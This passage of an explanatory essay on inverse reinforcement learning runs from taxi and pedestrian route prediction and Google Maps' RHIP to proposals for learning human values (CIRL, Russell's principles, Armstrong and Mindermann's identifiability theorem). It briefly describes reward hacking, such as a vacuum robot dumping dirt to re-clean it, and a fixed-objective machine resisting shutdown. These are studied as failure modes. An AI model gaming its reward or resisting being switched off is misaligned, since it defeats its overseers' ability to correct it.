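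The taxi drivers rated accidents, construction and the time of day as the strongest influences on their routes. The companion study therefore added features for the time and day and for traffic reports, which the researchers collected every 15 minutes. It also gave each road segment its own feature, so the model could learn to favor or avoid a road for reasons missing from the map data. A penalty on large weights kept the model from using these extra features to memorize the training trips.

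The study compared this model with Markov models, which look up what drivers did before in similar circumstances. One kind predicts the next turn from the last few road segments. Another uses the destination, which it locates in one cell of a grid laid over the city. On 55,725 decisions, the results were as follows:

| Model | Correct turns |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 46.4% |
| Best Markov model using the destination | 85.8% |
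| Best Markov model using recent segments | 86.2% |
| Maximum entropy without traffic or time | 91.0% |
| Maximum entropy with traffic and time | 93.2% |

The full model made about half as many errors as the best Markov model. Dividing the city into smaller grid cells to specify the destination more precisely made the Markov models less accurate. With the whole city in one cell, which gave no information about the destination, the Markov model was right 85.8% of the time. With four million cells, it was right only 59.3% of the time, because the training data rarely included anyone who had been at the same intersection and heading for the same cell. The maximum-entropy model can use the exact destination because it doesn't need separate examples for each one. It learns which roads drivers prefer and uses planning to predict how they will reach a destination.

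On whole routes, the full model matched 82.6% of the distance on average, and it matched at least 90% of the distance on 61.0% of trips. The fastest-route program scored 72.5% and 44.0%, and the best Markov model scored 62.5% and 30.1%. The full model's lead over the fastest route was about ten percentage points of distance, compared with 6.4 in the other study. The fastest-route scores are nearly the same in both studies, which suggests that the test trips were about equally hard. But this time the researchers trained on 80% of the trips instead of 20%, so the extra features don't account for all of the improvement.

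Giving each road its own weight also has a drawback, because the weight for a street in Pittsburgh can't be used in another city, unlike a weight on left turns, which can apply even where no cab has been recorded.

Ziebart and colleagues originally wanted to recommend routes, including what their 2007 abstract called cab drivers' traffic-avoiding tricks. In the companion paper, the researchers concede that the quality of a recommendation is hard to assess, so they tested predictions instead. A route that a cab driver is likely to take is probably sensible, but none of these tests measured whether other drivers would be better off taking it.

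### Guessing the destination

A navigation program could warn a driver of an accident ahead without being told where the driver is going, if it could infer the destination from the first part of the trip. Bayes' rule makes this possible. Suppose a driver has gone from A to B. The probability of a destination is then

P(dest | path from A to B) ∝ P(dest) × Z(B to dest) / Z(A to dest),

where Z(B to dest) is the sum of exp(−cost) over all routes from B to that destination, and Z(A to dest) is the same sum from A. The cost of the path already driven is the same for every destination, so it cancels out. The backward pass used in training can compute these sums.

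The ratio measures how much progress the driver has made toward each destination. In an invented example, a western and an eastern destination each cost 5 to reach from A. After the driver has gone some way west to B, the western one costs 3 and the eastern one 7. Counting only the cheapest route to each, the ratios are

west: e⁻³ / e⁻⁵ ≈ 7.4

east: e⁻⁷ / e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.14.

If the two destinations were equally likely at the start, the western one now has a probability of 98%. If only one trip in ten goes west, that probability is 86%.

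Ziebart and colleagues tested destination prediction on trips that ended at one of five places around the city, using the training trips to set the initial probabilities. In one example, a driver headed west, which would have been a very inefficient way to reach any of the three eastern destinations, so the model gave almost all the probability to the other two. The route fitted both of these well, so their relative probabilities depended mostly on the initial ones. Their graph plots accuracy between 40% and 90% when the model had observed up to about 40% of a trip. That is better than the 20% expected from random guessing, but choosing among five places is much easier than predicting the destination of a real taxi trip, which can end anywhere.

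The companion study removed this restriction. It compared the method with Predestination, a system by John Krumm and Eric Horvitz that divides the map into cells and assumes that drivers take efficient paths through them. The researchers used their own version of Predestination with a simpler set of initial probabilities, and gave the maximum-entropy model the same ones. On 1,881 test trips, the average distance in kilometers between the predicted and true destinations was as follows, taking the best version of each method at each stage:

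| Share of trip observed | Markov model | Predestination | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.31 | 7.74 | 6.70 |
| 20% | 8.50 | 7.26 | 5.81 |
| 40% | 7.91 | 5.17 | 5.01 |
| 60% | 7.58 | 4.46 | 4.70 |
| 80% | 6.94 | 3.95 | 3.98 |
| 90% | 6.40 | 3.69 | 3.13 |

Maximum entropy was clearly better early in the trip, when a warning would be most useful, but the two methods were about equal for much of the rest. Even with 90% of the trip observed, the prediction was off by more than 3 kilometers. The researchers point out that taxi drivers visit many more places than ordinary drivers, so a private car's destination should be considerably easier to predict.

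The early results also depend on averaging. After 10% of the trip, the most probable single destination was off by an average of 11.18 kilometers, while the probability-weighted average of all possible destinations was off by 6.70. If three destinations are equally likely and 10 kilometers apart, picking one gives an average error of 6.7 kilometers. The point in the middle is only 5.8 kilometers from each, but it isn't one of the destinations. A program meant to warn about a particular street would do better to use the whole distribution.

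### People walking indoors

A robot that shares a building with people also needs to predict their routes. *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians* (Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues, 2009) assumes that people walk efficiently toward some destination. Its method learns a cost function from features of the surroundings and uses the maximum-entropy model to predict where a person will go next. Ziebart's 2010 thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, reports that the evidence included weeks of recorded indoor movement.

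The taxi calculation applies directly to pedestrians. As someone crosses a room, the model updates the probability of each destination. For each destination, it can also compute where the person is likely to be at each later moment, then combine these forecasts, weighting each by the probability of its destination.

Learned costs should also transfer to a changed room. For example, if someone moves a table into a popular path, the program should be able to plan around it. Ziebart and colleagues say that their method generalizes to such physical changes, and even to entirely different environments.

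The forecasts let a robot trade off the time it takes to reach its goal against the disruption it causes. For example, a direct path might take 6 seconds with a 40% chance of getting in someone's way, while a detour takes 9 seconds with a 5% chance. If the robot's designer treats each disruption as equal to a 10-second delay, the direct path totals 6 + 4 = 10 seconds and the detour 9 + 0.5 = 9.5, so the robot takes the detour. If a disruption counts for only 5 seconds, the totals are 8 and 9.25, and the robot goes straight. The pedestrians' preferences are learned from data, but someone still has to choose how much weight to give to disrupting them.

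The paper's abstract reports a quantitative improvement but doesn't give its size. The taxi studies provide more detailed evidence of the approach's accuracy.

### Two hundred million road segments

The Pittsburgh researchers believed their inverse reinforcement learning problem was the largest yet studied, measured by the amount of demonstration data. Fifteen years later, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) applied the same family of methods to a road network with 200 million states, using 110 million trips for training and 10 million for evaluation.

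At this scale, one reason to learn a reward instead of a policy is that a reward takes less storage. A policy has to specify the best turn at every intersection for every possible destination, while a reward needs only one number for each move between road segments. The company can compute these numbers once and save them. When a user asks for directions, an ordinary search program uses them to find the best route.

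Training was the difficult part because maximum margin planning is fast but unreliable when behavior is noisy, while the maximum-entropy method is more robust but slow. Barnes and colleagues combined them in RHIP, which considers every possible sequence of the next H moves and assumes that the driver takes the highest-reward route from there. With H = 0 it is essentially maximum margin planning, with H = 1 it is the Boltzmann action model, and with no limit on H it is the maximum-entropy method.

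The best setting was H = 10, which also trained 70% faster than maximum entropy. The researchers suggest that people may also plan by weighing nearby options in detail and approximating the rest. A finite H also avoided the unstable training that occurred with maximum entropy when rewards came close to zero.

They compared the methods on nine urban areas, including Cairo, Manila and Nottingham. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the driver's route exactly. The fastest route was correct on 40.3% of car trips, and a version with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads was correct on 42.7%. The learned models did as follows:

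| Method | Weighted sum of features | Neural network plus a weight for every road |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin planning | 42.4% | 46.8% |
| Boltzmann action model | 45.2% | 49.9% |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2% | 50.1% |
| RHIP | 45.5% | 50.3% |

The small advantage that maximum entropy had over the action model in Pittsburgh had almost disappeared. For mopeds and scooters, the action model was slightly ahead, with 55.5% against 54.9% for the larger reward model. A more flexible reward improved every method by more than four points, while switching among the three probabilistic methods changed the result by less than one.

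Worldwide, RHIP with the larger reward model exactly matched 49.6% of car trips, up from 42.8% with the hand-tuned penalties. Barnes and colleagues report this increase of 6.8 percentage points as a gain of 15.9% relative to the old score. These figures can't be compared directly with the Pittsburgh ones, since an exact match is a much stricter test than sharing 90% of the distance. Training took the equivalent of 1.4 years on a single graphics processor.

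Most of the model's 360 million parameters are separate weights for individual stretches of road, and some of them correct mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, the map data marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. The hand-tuned penalties therefore recommended a long, narrow detour. Drivers used the gated road anyway, so the model learned a large positive adjustment for that road. The adjustment corrects the map error rather than showing that drivers prefer roads like this one.

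The learned rewards were also partly specific to each region. The researchers trained a separate model for each region, and accuracy dropped when they used one region's model in another. They take this drop as a sign that preferences differ between places, though differences in road design or map data quality could also cause it.

The trips came from people using the app's navigation, so many drivers were presumably following a route that Google Maps had suggested. If so, some of their behavior reflects how the old system ranked routes as well as what the drivers preferred. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge the more general problem that, even after they filtered out poor recordings, the model will have learned some rewards that do not match users' preferences.

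## Why was inverse reinforcement learning offered as a way to learn human values?

Researchers proposed inverse reinforcement learning as a way to learn human values because people are bad at writing down what they want, but their behavior gives evidence of it. This proposal came long after the method. The main papers of 1998 to 2010 instead present the method as a way to explain animal behavior, spare engineers the work of tuning rewards, and predict what drivers and pedestrians will do.

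### What was said before 2011

The early papers on inverse reinforcement learning come closest to the idea of learning human values in a 2004 footnote, where Abbeel and Ng remarked on "personal happiness" as a driver's true reward. They did not suggest that a car should find out what makes its driver happy. Chajewska and Koller had come nearer to the idea in 2000, when they wanted a program to estimate what a client valued so it could give better advice, but their program asked questions about one decision at a time.

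Other writers did want machines to learn human values, but by different methods. The blog post *Magical Categories* quotes and criticizes a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard to train simple machines to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then build what they learned into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values. Hibbard's machine would learn what happiness looks like rather than infer people's goals from their choices. A machine that values the look of happiness has a reason to produce smiles by any means available.

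Yudkowsky (2004) made a more ambitious proposal in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. As Tarleton (2010) describes it in a paper of the same title, designers should build a system that discovers which goals people would, on reflection, want machines to have, instead of programming in a particular moral theory.

Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009), in *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence*, made an argument close to Ng and Russell's without mentioning it. They distinguished machines that follow rules for particular situations from machines that choose actions by their expected results, which is nearly the distinction between a policy and a reward. They argued that a very intelligent machine's rules would fail in new circumstances, so it would need explicit values "that fully reflect those of humanity". They added that such values are hard to write down because people cannot observe the causes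 of their own moral intuitions.

The term "value learning" came later. The LessWrong entry *Value learning* traces the idea to Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011). Dewey argued that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent might maximize its reward in ways that people do not value. He proposed an agent that considers every possible utility function and weights each by its probability.

*Superintelligence 21*, a set of reading-group notes on a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives an example of how a reinforcement learner differs from a value learner. Suppose an owner keeps telling a machine that certain actions are "friendly". A reinforcement learner might start trying to hear the word as often as possible, while a value learner would treat it as a clue about what to value.

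Dewey's agent needs a way to derive probabilities from evidence, and Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning already offered one for MDPs. By 2015, Russell and others were suggesting inverse reinforcement learning as a way to learn human values. An earlier suggestion may exist, but the founding papers do not contain one.

### The case for learning the objective

The argument begins with the failures of objectives written by hand. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares argues that a very intelligent machine will act as programmed, and the program may not match well what its designers intended. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) trace the worry to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who in 1960 warned against giving a purpose to a machine that people cannot effectively interfere with. Their example is a vacuum robot that gets a reward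 each time it cleans up dirt. Once the room is clean, the robot gets no more reward, so its optimal policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, over and over.

Russell, a co-author of that paper, later made the case to a wider audience in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) and in a podcast interview the next year, 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*. He objects to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which the designer supplies a fixed objective and the machine treats it as completely known. Such a machine has a reason to resist being switched off, whatever the objective, because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. Russell proposes three principles instead:

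1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences.
2. The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behavior is the ultimate source of information about them.

Inverse reinforcement learning belongs to Russell's third principle. He means behavior in a broad sense, including conversation and books. A machine could use these to form a prior about people in general, then refine it for a particular person. In his example of how such an inference can go wrong, someone who takes money from a cash machine is probably making a withdrawal, but might be a thief or an actor. If the person steps back and does it all again on camera, acting becomes the best explanation.

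The second principle is supposed to make the machine safe. In an invented example, a machine has a plan that is worth 10 to its owner with probability 0.7 and −15 with probability 0.3. Going ahead is worth 7 − 4.5 = 2.5 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the machine lets its owner decide, and the owner knows which case holds, the plan goes ahead only when it is good. The average is then 7, so the machine gains by leaving the off switch alone. The same calculation gave the uncertain car a reason to ask about crashes.

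The machine gains from deferring only if it is uncertain about the plan's value and the owner's judgment is good enough. A machine that is certain the plan is worth 10 gains nothing by waiting for permission. If the owner decides wrongly one time in ten, deferring is still worth 5.85, but if the owner is wrong half the time, it is worth only 1.25 and the machine does better to go ahead.

### Fetching coffee without wanting it

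A simple way to use inverse reinforcement learning would be to watch a person, infer the person's reward and give it to the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out two flaws in this. The first is that the robot would adopt the person's desires as its own. For example, a robot that watches someone in the morning can learn that the person wants coffee, but it should then help the person get coffee, not try to get coffee for itself. The correction is to give the robot the fixed objective of maximizing the person's reward and have it treat everything it observes as information about that reward.

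The early researchers had little reason to distinguish between adopting a person's preferences and doing what the person wants. A car that adopts a driver's preferences about lanes and collisions does what the driver wants, because it is in the same place doing the same job. The two aims differ when the robot is a separate agent living alongside the person.

The second flaw is that the standard method assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching. But making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it. A good teacher would show where the spare coffee is and explain what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long, and a good learner would ask what the buttons do.

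Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore describe the problem as a game for two players, a human H and a robot R, which they call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. At each step both players see the state of the world, choose actions and see each other's choice. Both then receive the same reward,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where θ stands for the human's preferences. The human knows θ from the start, and the robot has only a prior over its possible values. The rules do not tell the human to teach or the robot to learn. Both have a reason to do so because the robot earns more for both of them when it knows θ.

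Games in which each player has private information are usually extremely hard to solve. In this game, θ is the only private information, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues can convert it into a planning problem for a single agent that cannot see the whole state. With 100 states of the world and 10 possible values of θ, that problem has 1,000 hidden states. They also prove that at least one optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's current beliefs about θ, so the players don't need to remember how those beliefs arose.

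A small example shows why an expert demonstration is not always the best lesson. A person and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The person goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Someone who thought only of the first turn would make two staples. The robot, assuming the person is an expert, would infer that θ is below 0.5, use the average of that range, 0.25, and make 90 staples. If the person made one of each instead, the robot would infer that the two are equally valuable and make 50 of each.

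| Person makes | Robot makes | Value of person's items | Value of robot's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 1.02 | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 1.00 | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The person gives up 0.02 to gain 4.10. Making one of each gives a total of 51 for any θ, while making two staples gives 92(1 − θ) and making two paperclips gives 92θ. One of each is therefore the best choice whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554. An expert acting alone would choose it only if θ were exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that violate the usual assumption of expert behavior.

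A simulation tested this with a robot that used maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to learn which parts of a grid were valuable. One simulated person acted as an expert. The other, a teacher, chose a path that balanced its own reward against giving the robot an informative set of feature totals. Across 500 randomly chosen rewards, with 3 or 10 features, the robot did significantly better with the teacher. In one illustrated example, the teacher visited both good areas, while the expert went straight to the best one and stayed there, so the robot learned little from the expert about anywhere else.

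The robot also learned most when it expected the person to be moderately imperfect. If it expected random behavior, it learned nothing from the demonstration, and if it expected perfection, too many rewards predicted the same path for it to tell them apart.

The experiment used no real people, and its simulated teacher had information about how the robot would interpret its path that an ordinary user would not have. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their solution assumes someone can program both players to follow an agreed strategy, which is impossible with a human. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) addresses this by using cognitive models of the person. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) compares the cooperative and standard approaches on a simulated cooking task with three ingredients and varying numbers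 of recipes. The cooperative version achieved more because the human chose actions that revealed the intended recipe and the robot interpreted them with that in mind. The researchers nevertheless describe themselves as "still far from addressing value alignment" in the real world.

### Can behavior separate goals from errors?

The most basic objection is that people make systematic mistakes, and behavior alone does not show which actions are mistakes. The forum post *Inferring Values from Imperfect Optimizers* raises this objection against a simple version of the proposal, in which a program assumes that people optimize perfectly and looks for the utility function that best explains their behavior. That function would treat people's errors as things they value.

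Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn the objection into a theorem. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which is whatever turns the reward into behavior, including all the person's biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy,

π = p(R),

and has to work out both p and R. Suppose someone makes coffee every morning. Perhaps this person likes coffee and plans well. But the same behavior fits a person who hates coffee and always does the opposite of what would be best, or one who has no preferences and acts from fixed habit. In fact every reward fits, because for any R there is a possible planner that ignores the reward and produces π.

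Watching the person in new environments can resolve much of the ordinary ambiguity, but it doesn't help here. If the coffee moves to another shelf, the coffee lover fetches it from there. The coffee hater who always chooses the worst action does the same, because reversing both the reward and the planner leaves every choice unchanged.

Choosing the simplest pair that fits, as scientists usually do with explanations, does not reliably identify the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits contains enough information to generate the policy, so no pair can be much shorter than the policy. But a reward that restates the policy, combined with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward, is hardly longer than the policy, so this pair is among the simplest. The reversed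 pair is about as simple as the true one, because it needs only two extra minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true explanation is considerably longer than these, because it would have to specify the strength of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their claim about length is a conjecture, and program length depends on the programming language. But the reversed pair is a problem even if the conjecture is false.

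They answer their own objection by saying that the observer needs what they call normative assumptions, assumptions about goals and rationality that it cannot get from observation. People must already share some of these, since they often agree about what another person wants and when that person has made a mistake. Assuming that people usually act for their goals rather than against them would rule out the coffee hater.

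It would not settle whether a fourth cup is a preference or a bad habit, and people's judgments vary on such questions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways, and another in which participants disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The theorem therefore leaves open the possibility of learning values from behavior, but someone has to choose the assumptions. The methods of 1998 to 2010 all assumed that the expert was optimal or nearly optimal, or made errors that followed a known formula.

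### When the model of the person is wrong

An algorithm with the wrong assumptions can return a wrong reward and be confident about it. In an invented example, a pastry gives someone 6 units of pleasure at once and 10 units of discomfort an hour later. The person divides each future feeling by 1 plus the delay in hours, a pattern known as hyperbolic discounting. At the counter, the pastry seems to be worth

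6 − 10/2 = 1,

so the person buys it. An hour earlier, it seemed to be worth

6/2 − 10/3 ≈ −0.3,

so the person had planned not to. Suppose this happens on nine mornings out of ten. A learner that uses the Boltzmann action model with a temperature of 1, and does not allow for the bias, will conclude that buying is worth about 2.2 more than not buying. A helpful robot would then start bringing pastries.

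One reply is to model the bias. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), who inferred people's preferences along with specific biases, such as hyperbolic discounting. Another method they describe first assumes random errors, then adapts to the behavior of an agent that errs systematically. These methods improve on the Boltzmann model when they include the right bias, but hundreds of biases are known, and a designer may leave out the one that matters.

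In the pastry example, the learner can begin with a wide range of possible rewards and still become nearly certain of a wrong one, because it treats its model of the person as correct. Once it is certain, it has no reason to ask questions or accept correction. Uncertainty about the reward is therefore not enough protection, and Russell's second principle also has to cover uncertainty about how people make mistakes.

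A similar problem affects language models when developers train them on people's comparisons of answers. A common method fits a reward to these comparisons using the same exponential formula as the Boltzmann action model. If raters choose the longer of two equally good answers three times out of four, the fitted reward for the longer one is higher by log 3, or about 1.1. The fitted reward is the same whether the raters really prefer detail or habitually mistake length for quality. This method is related to inverse reinforcement learning but is not an example of it, because it learns from judgments instead of demonstrations.

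### What people do and what they would endorse

Even a perfect account of what people try to do might not describe what they would approve of. The blog post *AI Ethics* (2017) presents inverse reinforcement learning as a technique that others had proposed for teaching robots moral and social norms through observation. But people also break norms, so a robot that learns by watching drivers will often observe speeding.

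In the 80,000 Hours interview, Russell accepts that people's actions can differ from their preferences. His example is that people keep burning fossil fuels although they do not want the Earth to be mostly uninhabitable for centuries. He hopes that machines could help people notice such discrepancies and act more in line with their preferences. Because he defines behavior broadly, complaints, apologies, votes and plans that people fail to keep can also be evidence of what they prefer. A machine that observed the pastry buyer resolving every evening to stop would have evidence that the purchases do not simply reflect the buyer's preferences.

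This reply works best when people's statements about their values are stable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the answers can change with even the order of the questions. A machine would then have to decide which answer to believe, which again requires an assumption about when people judge well. Yudkowsky proposed aiming directly at what people would want on reflection, but Tarleton acknowledges that parts of the proposal are underspecified.

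Machines can also change the preferences they are supposed to learn. Russell argues that recommendation programs, which try to maximize viewing or clicks, can succeed by making users' tastes more extreme and so easier to predict. If a program then inferred those users' preferences from their clicks, it would appear to be serving them well. A designer who wants a machine to satisfy human preferences therefore has to specify whether to use people's preferences from before or after the machine influenced them.

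Finally, the cooperative game has only one human. The taxi study estimated a single set of weights for 25 drivers, which was reasonable for predicting routes, but people often want incompatible things. According to the interview's summary of his book, Russell sees problems with both obvious solutions. Machines that serve only their owners favor owners who care less about others. If a machine instead serves all of humanity equally, it may leave its owner to help people in greater need, and few customers would buy one.
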